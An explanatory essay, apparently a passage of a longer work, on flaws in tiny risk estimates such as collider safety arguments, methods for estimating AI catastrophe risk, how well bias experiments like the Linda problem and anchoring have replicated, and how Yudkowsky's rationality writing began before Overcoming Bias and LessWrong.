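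"Probing the Improbable" divides the flaws in a risk estimate into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age without knowing about radioactivity. The model may leave something out, as it did for the Castle Bravo nuclear test. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Small chances of error also add up over a long argument. One estimate put the strange-matter risk at Brookhaven at less than two in a billion a year, after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

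Ord and colleagues cited the selection effect as a flaw that physicists had missed at Brookhaven, where the collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the safety argument. But Kent found mistakes in the correction, and if Thomas is right, survival was better evidence than Tegmark and Bostrom allowed. The episode therefore supports Ord and colleagues' case for expecting errors even more strongly than they realised.

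They then turned to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which had not yet started its experiments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster, but that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. With a figure that small, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument behind it is flawed.

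Suppose people would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiments. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume it was that low without a substantial argument. But they admitted that people have very little idea what this chance should be, and they gave no reason to think it was higher. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and most mistakes the physicists could have made would leave the Earth unharmed.

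Having more than one argument can reduce the risk, and Mangano and a colleague, Steven Giddings, gave three. They argued first that any black holes would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, dangerous ones would still need to shed their electric charge, which stable black holes seemed unable to do. If that was wrong too, cosmic rays should already have made black holes that swallowed certain dense stars, yet astronomers can still see those stars. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in a million. That chance could be far higher if the arguments share a mistaken assumption.

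The collider has since run for years without destroying the Earth. That outcome was almost certain whether the risk was one in ten million or one in a billion, so it does little to show which estimate was better.

### The falling pencil

If any argument could be wrong, no imaginable danger can be ruled out completely. When the whole future is at stake, even a small probability of disaster may seem a reason to avoid almost any action. Ord and colleagues used the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world, but they argued that nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

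This works for pencils because there is no reason to favour either side. It works less well when someone has invented a mechanism. Physicists had serious theories in which colliders might make black holes, but an imaginative person could also describe how dropping a pencil might lead to a disaster. The formula doesn't determine how much probability to give her story. She still has to show that it deserves more probability than the opposite story, in which dropping the pencil prevents a disaster.

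A second objection is that uncertainty could lower a risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agreed that this is true in general, but when an estimate starts at one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher. The same reasoning also lowers very confident predictions of doom. If an argument puts the probability of extinction at 99.9 per cent but has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, and the probability would be 20 per cent if it were flawed, the overall probability falls to about 92 per cent. They also repeated Yudkowsky's remark that lottery organisers successfully predict probabilities below one in a million, so tiny estimates are sometimes right.

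They also applied the method to their own paper. Even if it had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, and readers should therefore usually take safety reports at face value, the 10 per cent chance that it was right would raise an estimated risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a version of the pencil objection called "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a mugger gets his way by threatening something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to matter. It replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because people who worry about AI claim probabilities that are far from tiny. Even if that's true, the case then depends on whether those probabilities are any good. *Big Bang, Low Bar* accepts that they come from imprecise and disputed expert judgments, but argues that people who can't avoid a choice have nothing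 better to use.

### Putting numbers on AI

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds no standard method for estimating the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Each estimate reflects one person's views on how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to control and how well governments will cope. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores the ways it might happen, but does not convert the scores into a probability without an explicit model and supporting evidence.

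Engineers have long built risk models for nuclear reactors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the *fault tree*, which starts from an accident and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means that several things must all go wrong, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Human extinction fits an AND gate because, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment people live in, leave the rest unable to survive or have children, and defeat attempts to respond. If each of these three conditions had a 10 per cent chance once the earlier ones were met, the total would be 1 in 1,000. But if the tree omitted another route with a chance of 1 in 100, the true risk would be about eleven times higher. For AI, experts disagree about both the structure of the tree and the probabilities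 in it.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, treat the missing branches as the main problem. They propose that some people write detailed disaster scenarios while others estimate, as an insurer would, how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. But detail led Tversky and Kahneman's students to overrate the likelihood of the feminist bank teller, and Bostrom distrusted good stories. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenarios to be detailed about causes and possible remedies, but their analysis favours keeping the writers and estimators independent. This should stop writers from judging how likely their own stories are, though the estimators still have to read those stories and could be swayed by the detail.

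Some risks from AI are frequent enough to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer to each of a set of test questions, then uses the results to forecast the worst question it will meet in use. If a fraction p of questions carry a risk above some limit, the chance of meeting at least one among n questions is

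1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 per cent after 1,000 questions and 63 per cent after 100,000. This method resembles Bostrom's exception for asteroids, where scientists use common small events to estimate rare large ones. The forecast depends on users asking the same mix of questions as the test set contains, so it can miss a danger from a kind of use nobody tested.

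## Have the bias experiments held up, and does knowing them help?

Without a model or a record of past disasters, an estimate of danger is one person's judgment. Yudkowsky's biases chapter described experiments on how such judgments go wrong. He expected some readers not to believe them, and told anyone who suspected a badly designed experiment that psychologists had already tried the obvious changes and the results were robust.

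He wrote this in 2006, before psychologists began repeating their classic experiments on a large scale. When researchers recently repeated a large set of published studies from the social and behavioural sciences, they got the same result only about half the time. One common explanation is *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. Suppose 40 teams test an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it by luck. On average, two teams will find it. If only those two publish, the effect will look real to people who read the journals.

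Psychologists often measure the size of an effect with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within each group. If the answers follow bell curves and d is 0.5, a random member of the group with the higher average will give a higher answer than a random member of the other group 64 per cent of the time. If d is 0, either person is equally likely to give the higher answer.

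### One success and one failure for hindsight

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 work on hindsight bias have had conflicting results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the finding with 890 participants and an effect size of d = 0.60. The other two failed, but they may be a single study, since both added the same unusual question about symptoms of depression.

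Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, report that they did not find the bias among 431 Brazilians. People who knew how a story had ended gave about the same probabilities as people who didn't. The combined effect size across all comparisons was only d = 0.12. The summary gives a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.37, which is oddly uneven around 0.12. That range also excludes zero, although the summary reports no difference between the groups, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

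Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.60 and 0.12. With 431 people in two equal groups, chance would rarely move the result by more than 0.2. But this experiment divides people among several endings, so each comparison involves far fewer people. The Brazilians may also have read the stories differently.

Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on predictions. People who are told an experiment's result tend to think it more likely to happen again than people who only imagine that result. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records this replication as a success, with 608 participants and an effect size of d = 0.40.

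Hindsight bias therefore looks real in at least some settings, and the drawbridge case is separate evidence for it. But the Brazilian result is a reason not to assume that everyone looking back on a disaster will be equally biased.

### Which anchors work?

There is much more evidence for anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and finds an average effect of 0.825 on a scale almost identical to d. With an effect of that size, a person who saw the high number gives a higher estimate than a person who saw the low one about 72 per cent of the time. The average stays large after a correction for publication bias.

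But the anchoring effect varies widely between studies, and chance explains only about 6 per cent of the variation. Anchors seem to have less effect, or none, when they are random, when they measure something different from the answer, or when people merely happen to see them. The biases chapter's most memorable example used a random anchor, a number from a spinning wheel. The effect also seems to shrink when researchers pay people for accuracy or try to correct the bias, although the chapter had claimed that it was just as strong, or nearly so, when people were paid or warned.

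The weakest kind is *incidental anchoring*, in which a person sees a number but isn't asked to compare anything with it. Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychological research, describes a replication that found a d of just 0.04. A meta-analysis of the published studies produced a different result, despite an attempt to correct for publication bias. The same problem may affect the 0.825, since a correction can only estimate how many failed studies went unpublished.

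Evidence from real payments is harder to dismiss. *Anchoring in Payment* reports 16 field studies, with 21,997 participants, in which customers paid what they wanted. Anchors changed what people paid with their own money as well as what they said they would pay. However, *Anchoring in economics* pools 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept for it, and finds a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported.

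These results support Yudkowsky's example of the Substance P expert, whose best guess is in terawatts, the same unit as the limits he has to give. They weaken his argument about *The Terminator*, because if a film works as an anchor at all, it resembles the kinds of anchor with the weakest evidence.

### The soup experiment

The chapter cited work by the marketing researcher Brian Wansink twice, first for the claim that a sign reading "Limit 12 per customer" made shoppers buy more soup, and again as its evidence that anchoring is about as strong in real situations as in the laboratory. Wansink and colleagues (1998), in *An Anchoring and Adjustment Model of Purchase Quantity Decisions*, reported two field experiments and two laboratory studies. In the last study, consumers who thought of a number of their own could resist the shop's number. The chapter left out this result, which was hopeful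 for anyone wanting to correct the bias.

Wansink came under public scrutiny in 2016, and in 2018 a Cornell University committee found that he had committed academic misconduct. The committee listed misreported data, problematic statistics, inappropriate authorship and a failure to document and preserve results properly, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Prof Brian Wansink Resigns After Academic Misconduct Investigation* (2018). Wansink resigned. In a statement in Retraction Watch's *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was “no fraud, no intentional misreporting”* (2018), he admitted some errors, such as giving the wrong ages for preschool children in two papers, and complained that the committee had given no details or examples.

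The committee's finding was about his research in general, and the committee didn't say whether the soup experiment was sound. Yudkowsky could not have known this in 2006. Readers today have good reason to disregard the soup result until someone replicates it, and can rely on the field studies of payments instead.

### What did people think the Linda question meant?

When Loosemore complained about the Linda problem on SL4, he suggested removing the ambiguity by stating that the bank teller in the second statement may or may not be a feminist. He thought that people normally fill in what a speaker leaves out, and that experimenters who ignore this habit learn little about how people reason. He offered his explanation of the flood experiment only as a possibility that somebody would have to test.

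Psychologists had been arguing about this for years. Hertwig and Gigerenzer objected to what they called content-blind norms, rules such as the conjunction rule that researchers apply regardless of what the question is about. In their studies, many people didn't take "probability" in the Linda problem in its mathematical sense. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible, and Linda is more plausible as a feminist bank teller than as just a bank teller. People were more likely to follow the conjunction rule when the context made the mathematical meaning clear.

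Gigerenzer had made a broader attack in 1991, writing that "biases are not biases". Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that he had misrepresented their position and ignored important evidence. He had claimed that the errors would disappear if researchers asked how often something happens instead of how probable a single event is. They answered that people also make large, systematic errors when they judge frequencies.

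Kahneman and Hertwig then designed experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. They asked people to imagine 100 women like Linda. Some people estimated how many were bank tellers, and others estimated how many were "bank tellers and feminists".

Hertwig suspected that some people would take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean both groups added together, which is what "friends and colleagues" can mean on a party invitation. A third group therefore estimated how many "are bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to misread. Hertwig predicted that this wording would eliminate the effect, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. They also used a second character, James, a college dropout from a family of artists, and asked about Republicans and artists.

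Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people. The average answers, out of 100, were:

| People like Linda or James who are... | First experiment, 2001 | Second, 2001 | Third, 2001 | Replication, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linda:** feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 58.4 |
| bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
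| both, worded with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| both, worded with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| **James:** artists | 41.0 | 45.1 | 47.1 | 36.2 |
| Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| both, worded with "and" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| both, worded with "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

The second experiment in 2001 supported Hertwig's view. With "and are", the average estimates for both characters fell almost exactly to the estimate for the unlikely group alone. In 2021 the wording made no difference, and the effect size (d) was about 0.5 with either version. People thought there were about twice as many feminist bank tellers as bank tellers, which is impossible.

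The 2021 averages show why the extra wording matters. If 18 per cent of the people who saw the plain "and" had added the two groups together and answered 58, and everyone else had answered 10, the average would have been about 18.6, close to the 18.8 in the experiment. A fairly small number of misreadings could therefore explain that result, but they can't easily explain the average of 19.6 for the clearer wording.

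The 2021 result for the James question counts against the other side, because people estimated slightly fewer Republican artists than Republicans, as they should. The same participants answered both questions, so the difference must come from the stories and categories. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the conjunction effect depends on context.

This weakens the chapter's statement that the conjunction fallacy had survived every test meant to disprove it. Kahneman was right that the effect can persist when problems use frequencies or clearer wording, but adding a plausible detail doesn't always produce it. Each added detail still makes a forecast less likely to come true, but we can't assume that people believe a forecast too readily just because it is detailed.

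Yudkowsky later answered the "not a feminist" reading, and Collins quotes two of his arguments in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. The first is that most bank tellers are probably not active feminists, even if they went on demonstrations in college, so "bank teller" should still rank first when people take it to mean "bank teller but not a feminist". But this depends on what people believe about Linda. Participants in the 2021 replication thought 58 in 100 women like her were feminists, and someone who thinks the same of women like her who work in banks could reasonably rank the feminist bank teller first.

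The second argument is stronger. Tversky and Kahneman had also run a version in which each person saw only one of the two statements, so there was no contrast to suggest that "bank teller" meant "not a feminist". Participants ranked five statements from most to least probable, and the feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3, compared with 4.4 for the bank teller. The study had only 86 participants, but the larger replication in 2021 also kept the two statements apart.

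Loosemore's explanation of the flood experiment could apply here too, since people who see only "bank teller" might not think of tellers who are feminists. This is close to the psychologists' own view that people judge the description in front of them.

### Money and company

*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* repeated the Linda experiment with small payments and found significantly fewer errors than Tversky and Kahneman had. Errors fell sharply when participants could discuss the question with others, especially when the group grew from two people to three. The paper concludes that the fallacy may not matter much in real economic decisions.

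These results don't show that individuals reason well about Linda, because we should expect groups to do much better than individuals when an error is common but easy to explain. Suppose 60 per cent of people get the answer wrong alone, and anyone who sees the right answer can convince the others. A pair then fails only if both miss it, which happens 36 per cent of the time, and a group of three fails 22 per cent of the time.

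A committee studying a possible catastrophe could benefit in the same way if one member notices the mistake and can demonstrate it. Doing so is easy in the Linda problem but much harder when the mistake is a missing term in a physics calculation.

The payments also bear on the chapter's remark that people don't become smarter because the survival of humankind is at stake. Yudkowsky supported it with an experiment in China that offered people the equivalent of three months' salary and still found a bias. He argued that people make these mistakes because they don't know how to do better. The Linda and anchoring results suggest that rewards help when people already have a better method and only need to make the effort to use it. They are less likely to help someone estimate the chance of extinction, since nobody has a reliable method for that.

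### Is a useful shortcut still a bias?

Later in the argument on SL4, Loosemore described two ways to understand the mental processes behind these errors. They could be bad strategies that corrupt otherwise rational thought, or they could be essential parts of a powerful system that doesn't work by logical reasoning. He thought the research mostly assumed the first.

Yudkowsky answered that psychologists study the errors to identify the shortcuts, and mentioned researchers who emphasise "fast and frugal" heuristics and look for their evolutionary purpose. The two men agreed more than the tone of their messages suggests, since both accepted that the same process could give good answers in ordinary life and wrong ones in an experiment.

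They disagreed more about which of those results matters. *Heuristics & Biases*, a reference page from the LessWrong community on GreaterWrong, gives the example of a volleyball player who may know the mathematics of a ball's flight but would be foolish to calculate it during a game. Her quick judgment is good because she has seen thousands of balls land. People can improve their shortcuts for judging strangers or prices in the same way. They get no such practice with human extinction, so even if Gigerenzer is right about everyday reasoning, that doesn't make intuition about extinction any more trustworthy.

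### How far do people's numbers drift?

The chapter also drew its evidence on scope neglect from studies that didn't involve drowning birds. Toronto residents would pay little more to clean up every polluted lake in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one region. People in four western American states would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one. Since the pattern appears across such different questions, it is unlikely that something odd about the birds produced the result. However, most of these studies asked about hypothetical payments.

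One proposed explanation is that people feel the size of a loss on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount to what they will pay. In the drinking-water study, that would mean an extra $4.11 for every tenfold increase in the death rate. Kahneman and his colleagues suggested instead that people start with their feeling about one typical victim and then add a little for the number of victims. The drinking-water study's two averages can't show which explanation is right, or even whether the increase is logarithmic.

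The evidence for overconfidence was also broad by the time Yudkowsky wrote. A 1982 review covered 34 experiments by 23 researchers, and its clearest result was that people are too sure of their answers. When students named dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 per cent sure of finishing a project, they finished by those dates 13, 19 and 45 per cent of the time, respectively.

People are sometimes underconfident, and the chapter includes an example. Two psychologists asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between two job offers to estimate their chances of taking each. On average, the colleagues gave their preferred job a 66 per cent chance, but 23 of the 24 took it. Someone who had learned only to lower her confidence would have made a less accurate forecast here.

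### Does training help?

The chapter's best evidence that people can improve came from Alpert and Raiffa. Their participants answered questions, saw their scores, heard how earlier groups had done and listened to a long explanation of calibration. On a new set of questions, the true figure fell outside participants' 98 per cent ranges 19 per cent of the time, down from 34 per cent.

If people's errors follow a bell curve, a range that misses 34 per cent of the time must be about 2.4 times as wide to miss only 2 per cent of the time. Training seems to have made the ranges about 1.4 times as wide, assuming people's best guesses didn't improve.

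If the Substance P expert had taken this course and then done as well as the participants, the chance that a signal under his lower limit could set off the explosive would be about 10 per cent instead of 21, which is still ten times the 1 per cent he gave.

Explaining a bias without giving people practice has worked less well. In the drawbridge case, telling people to avoid hindsight bias made no difference. Loosemore tried the die problem after a week of reading arguments about the conjunction fallacy, but he did not check for it. He had forgotten the answer, was in a hurry, and chose the sequence with the most green without noticing that the first sequence was shorter. He thought this was a sensible response to instructions that had mentioned only the colours of the faces.

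The LessWrong page similarly says of its own community that learning about a bias doesn't seem to help people avoid it in real life, and that it can do harm, as Yudkowsky had warned when he discussed Taber and Lodge's students. It says LessWrong has turned towards teaching useful habits, such as changing one's mind by the right amount and resolving disagreements.

Unlike someone who just reads a list of biases, Alpert and Raiffa's participants practised, saw exactly how often they were wrong, and soon tried the same kind of task again. The experiment doesn't show which of these helped them improve, or whether the improvement lasted. It also used questions with known answers, such as how many eggs the United States produces. A forecaster can practise on questions like that, or on events due next month, and find out whether her ranges are too narrow. But she can't check whether the skill carries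 over to questions about extinction, because she will get no score on those.

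## Why did the rationality project begin before Overcoming Bias and LessWrong?

Yudkowsky began teaching people about probability and bias years before he had a blog. The magazine Asterisk repeats the common view that "rationalist writing" began as a genre in the comments section of Overcoming Bias, which opened in November 2006. By then he had been writing about Bayes' theorem for more than four years. Some of the events that might have drawn him to these subjects came too late to have done so:

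| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2001 | Yudkowsky argues about the children puzzle on the Extropians list |
| August 2002 | He posts part of a draft on Bayes' theorem to SL4 |
| October 2002 | Kahneman wins the Nobel prize in economics |
| 2003 | Jaynes's *Probability Theory* appears in print, and Yudkowsky publishes his introduction to Bayes' theorem |
| July 2003 | He explains the jargon of bias research to Corbin |
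| 2005 | He publishes his essay on scoring predictions and theories |
| June 2006 | He circulates drafts of his chapters on biases and AI |
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias opens |
| March 2009 | LessWrong opens |

### Prizes, books and spam filters

Kahneman won his prize weeks after Yudkowsky posted the draft, so the prize can't have started Yudkowsky's interest in Bayes' theorem. It's less clear whether his interest in bias research also came before the prize. The August draft makes a claim about how people misread test results, but the part he posted mentions no experiments. The first message that clearly shows he knew the research is from July 2003, nine months after the prize. The prize may have led someone to write the web page where he came across the field, or led Gilliam to think of the book he gave Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky doesn't mention the prize in either of his accounts of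 how he found the research.

A 1994 draft of Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, labelled "Fragmentary Edition", already had chapters on Cox's theorem and on testing hypotheses. Cambridge University Press printed the book five years after Jaynes died. American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* (2004) thanked him for freeing "every schoolchild and scholar" from myths about probability. In July 2003 Corbin could have sworn that the book, or a lot of its chapters, was online. According to a Schneider Lab page, which links to an old, incomplete version, the finished book is no longer online because of copyright issues with the publisher.

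The free draft could have helped Yudkowsky follow up his interest, since he was trying to use only material that was online. But it was already seven years old when Corbin posted the children puzzle, so it doesn't explain why his interest grew when it did.

Philosophers had also taken up Bayes' theorem. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described Bayesian epistemology as a twentieth-century movement, and *Bayes's Theorem* (Swinburne, 2002) collected papers from a British Academy symposium held on 10 March 2001. Two months after the symposium, Yudkowsky was astonished to learn that non-Bayesians existed, so he can't have been following the philosophers closely. By August 2002 he was using the revival to defend himself. When Christian L. mocked him for revering the theorem, Yudkowsky answered that "it's not just me", and that people often used "Bayesian rationalist" as a more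 precise term for a rationalist.

Many programmers learned of Bayes' theorem through spam filters. According to Coding Horror's *An Initiate of the Bayesian Conspiracy*, the programmer Paul Graham first publicised Bayesian spam filtering in mid-2002, in an essay called "A Plan for Spam". If a word appears in 20 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of wanted messages, finding it multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 20. The filter combines the ratios for many words, usually treating the words as independent, which they aren't, but it works well enough. The timing fits Yudkowsky's August draft, but spam filtering is a practical use of the theorem, and he says he already saw the theorem as a useful tool in 2001. Spam filters probably did more to bring him readers than to change his view. The Coding Horror post went from spam filters to praise for his 2003 essay.

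### What the Extropians already believed

The Extropians had been arguing about rationality since the 1990s. In February 1997 Max More, a leading Extropian, told a list member to read Karl Popper, the philosopher W. W. Bartley, or a shorter essay of his own on "pancritical rationalism". Bartley argued that rationalists should hold all their beliefs open to criticism, including their belief in rationality. They shouldn't try to justify their beliefs by resting them on a foundation, because the foundation would need justifying too.

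The list member, Gregor Houston, had objected that she would have to use rationality to criticise rationality, which seemed circular. It is circular, but this is less of a problem than he thought, because a method can fail by its own standard. For example, no experiment has confirmed the rule that we should believe only what experiments have confirmed.

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) lists reason and progress among the things transhumanists favour. When Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians about how to think, he therefore didn't have to persuade them that the subject mattered. Hanson, an economist in the same circle, had gone further and proposed betting markets on disputed scientific questions. In such a market, a contract might cost 30 cents and pay $1 if a claim turns out to be true. Someone who thinks the claim is 60 per cent likely would expect to gain 30 cents by buying it. Traders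 whose confidence is badly wrong tend to lose money, so the market gives people a reason to care about calibration.

But Yudkowsky's version of rationality also broke with More's. In pancritical rationalism, people are supposed to welcome criticism, but there is no rule for how far a given criticism should change their minds. Bayes' theorem provides a way to calculate this, and Yudkowsky hoped it would replace Popper's view of science. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* he called his earlier approach "Traditional Rationality" and described it as doing what the physicist Richard Feynman told you to do. From bias research he learned that there was a whole science beyond such advice.

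*Rationalism before the Sequences*, by the programmer Eric Raymond, describes what it was like to be a rationalist decades before Yudkowsky's blog posts. Raymond, who is about 20 years older than Yudkowsky, wanted to show that Yudkowsky's formative experiences were not unique, but he warned that treating the essay as an account of where Yudkowsky got his ideas would be "stupidly reductive". His warning seems right. The tradition explains why Yudkowsky had an audience on the mailing lists, but not why he changed direction, because other people with much the same background didn't.

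### Trouble with AI designs

Yudkowsky traced his interest in rationality to the stricter standard that had led him to throw out his AI designs. He became dissatisfied with how people reason as well. He recalled deciding that Traditional Rationality "was not strict enough" and turning to probability theory and cognitive psychology for a better standard. His account explains why someone whose job was designing AI took up both subjects at once, which the prize, the books and the Extropians do not explain.

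He also found that precision could save him time. His example was *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a program is told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, and is then told that Tweety is a penguin. In ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, so AI researchers had invented "nonmonotonic" logics in which it can. Yudkowsky had thought about these himself. With probabilities the problem mostly disappears. If 90 per cent of birds fly and no penguins do, the chance that Tweety flies is 90 per cent given that he is a bird, and zero given that he is a penguin. The program doesn't have to take back the first figure, which is still correct for a bird it has no other information about. Yudkowsky could imagine how long he might have spent on special cases without this idea, and he measured the time saved in "wasted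 careers".

Yudkowsky trusted his memory for causes more than his memory for dates, but the anchoring experiments showed that people are often wrong about why they think what they do. His account is more convincing because older messages support parts of it, such as his claims for Bayes' theorem in August 2002 and his arguments with Goertzel in 2003.

Arguments with other AI builders probably strengthened his resolve. They seldom ended in agreement, and some could not be settled by any theorem. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, accused the Singularity Institute of a "fundamental error" in overlooking the political process. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Settling this dispute required evidence about how governments handle dangerous technologies, which knowing Jaynes's work on probability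 would not have supplied.

Goertzel was a different case because he and Yudkowsky disagreed about what counts as a good reason to trust a plan. An essay on how to test an explanation could reach all the planners at once, including some Yudkowsky had never argued with, so he would not have to attack each plan separately. His 2005 essay on scoring theories is such an essay, although it says little about AI. His 2003 arguments with Goertzel and Hibbard came after the August draft, so they better explain why he continued the rationality project than why he began it.

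### Looking for programmers

The Singularity Institute also had to find people to build its AI. Yudkowsky's recruiting document, *So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer*, set very high standards and gave little weight to credentials. He wrote that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", but wouldn't hold anyone's "reckless youth" against them. One reader recalled that the document, or something like it, spent several pages on why the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and then said the team would probably work in Java.

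Other AI companies asked less of recruits. In *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, Voss (2002) wanted one or two full-time people in Los Angeles to help design, run and analyse tests for his company's system, and offered mostly equity and satisfaction, with a little cash. He could hope to find them by advertising. If Yudkowsky thought ordinary AI training taught the wrong habits, he would have to find candidates without that training or teach them himself.

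The Institute later said openly that it wanted to do both. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* described a plan for "attracting and creating" people who were trustworthy, altruistic and highly capable. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers had lived in a house in Santa Clara and worked on the Institute's projects. The next call for visitors encouraged people to apply even if they feared they weren't good enough, which suggests that the earlier standards had put some people off.

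Recruitment clearly became one purpose of the writing, but it is a weaker explanation of how the writing began. Yudkowsky posted part of the August 2002 draft to answer Christian L. and said he might never finish it, which would be odd if he meant it as a recruiting tool.

The invitation to write for *Global Catastrophic Risks* came too late to have started the rationality project. Yudkowsky had explained the jargon of bias research to Corbin almost three years before he circulated his drafts. But the invitation gave him a reason to collect the experiments in one place, and readers who already took catastrophes seriously.

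### What was ready when the blog opened

When Overcoming Bias opened, Yudkowsky had already written his two long essays on Bayes' theorem and drafted both book chapters. He had probably also written *Twelve Virtues of Rationality*, which writers usually date to 2006, although at least one catalogue lists it under 2009. The other works alone show that the project was under way.

*Twelve Virtues* reads more like a code of conduct than a textbook. The LessWrong Wiki's *Virtues of rationality* lists curiosity, relinquishment, lightness, evenness, argument, empiricism, simplicity, humility, perfectionism, precision, scholarship and a last virtue without a name. Yudkowsky used "humility" to mean taking specific steps to prepare for one's own mistakes, which is more demanding than the wiki's summary, "You're fallible". Under his definition, an engineer who admits that her estimate may be wrong is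 only being modest unless she also makes the beam thicker.

Evenness is the virtue closest to the biases chapter. Yudkowsky warned that if you look for flaws only in the arguments you dislike, every new kind of flaw you learn to detect makes you "that much stupider". Taber and Lodge's best-informed students had done much the same. Under scholarship, he recommends studying heuristics and biases, probability theory and decision theory, among other sciences. None of the twelve virtues is about AI, so a reader who had never heard of the Singularity could adopt all of them.

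The blog changed how much Yudkowsky wrote and who read it. The EA Forum lists Hanson and Yudkowsky as the blog's primary authors. *Rationality*, Quaerendo's abridgement of Yudkowsky's posts, describes them as the result of two years of daily writing, which would be roughly 700 posts. Before the blog, he had published a few very long essays that required readers to work through a great deal of arithmetic. Now they could read one idea a day. *Overcoming Bias Summaries* (Zahra, 2009) set out to reduce each post to a single sentence, which would have been impossible with the 2005 essay.

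Anyone on SL4 could already answer Yudkowsky, as Loosemore did, so blog comments were only partly new. But replies on the mailing list mainly reached people who had already joined it, while a newcomer who followed a link to a blog post found the objections underneath.

Hanson, Yudkowsky's co-author on the blog, was a professional economist who shared his interest in bias but disagreed with him about AI. They argued about AI there at such length that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In early March 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to LessWrong as its first content, arranged in thematic "sequences". Members could write their own posts, and Scott Alexander, later one of the best-known rationalist writers, soon became a regular contributor.

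### For its own sake, or for AI?

Yudkowsky described the purpose of the rationality project in more than one way. In Zahra's summaries, his first posts present rationality as a technique that people can train, and truth as both useful and satisfying in itself. His later posts in *The Craft and the Community* treat rationality as something society lacks. In one, he compares religion to a dead canary in a coal mine, since removing the canary doesn't remove the gas. He thought that even if everyone gave up religion tomorrow, people would still make the reasoning mistakes that had allowed it to last, so the real work would only be starting.

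He used a religious example again in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Mormons learn to expect a burning feeling in the heart as a sign that the Book of Mormon is true. Yudkowsky started with odds of a billion to one against the book. Suppose everyone would feel the burning if the book were true, and one person in ten would feel it even if the book were false, after being told to expect it. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so the odds after feeling it are still 100 million to one against. A believer could fairly reply that this result depends almost entirely on the starting odds. But Yudkowsky's main point was that there are rules about how much a feeling can prove, which is useful to know whatever one thinks about AI.

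The AI purpose is just as easy to document. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* presents the whole change as part of learning how to build a Friendly AI and survive. Notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011) show both purposes. Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts into two books on rationality, and he was going to a conference on artificial general intelligence to meet people who might help him build a Friendly AI team. The notes also describe a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet, which would help the public and show that "skill at making sense of the world" exists. The Institute would benefit if people believed in that skill, because it was asking them to trust its judgment on a question much harder to check than those about diet.

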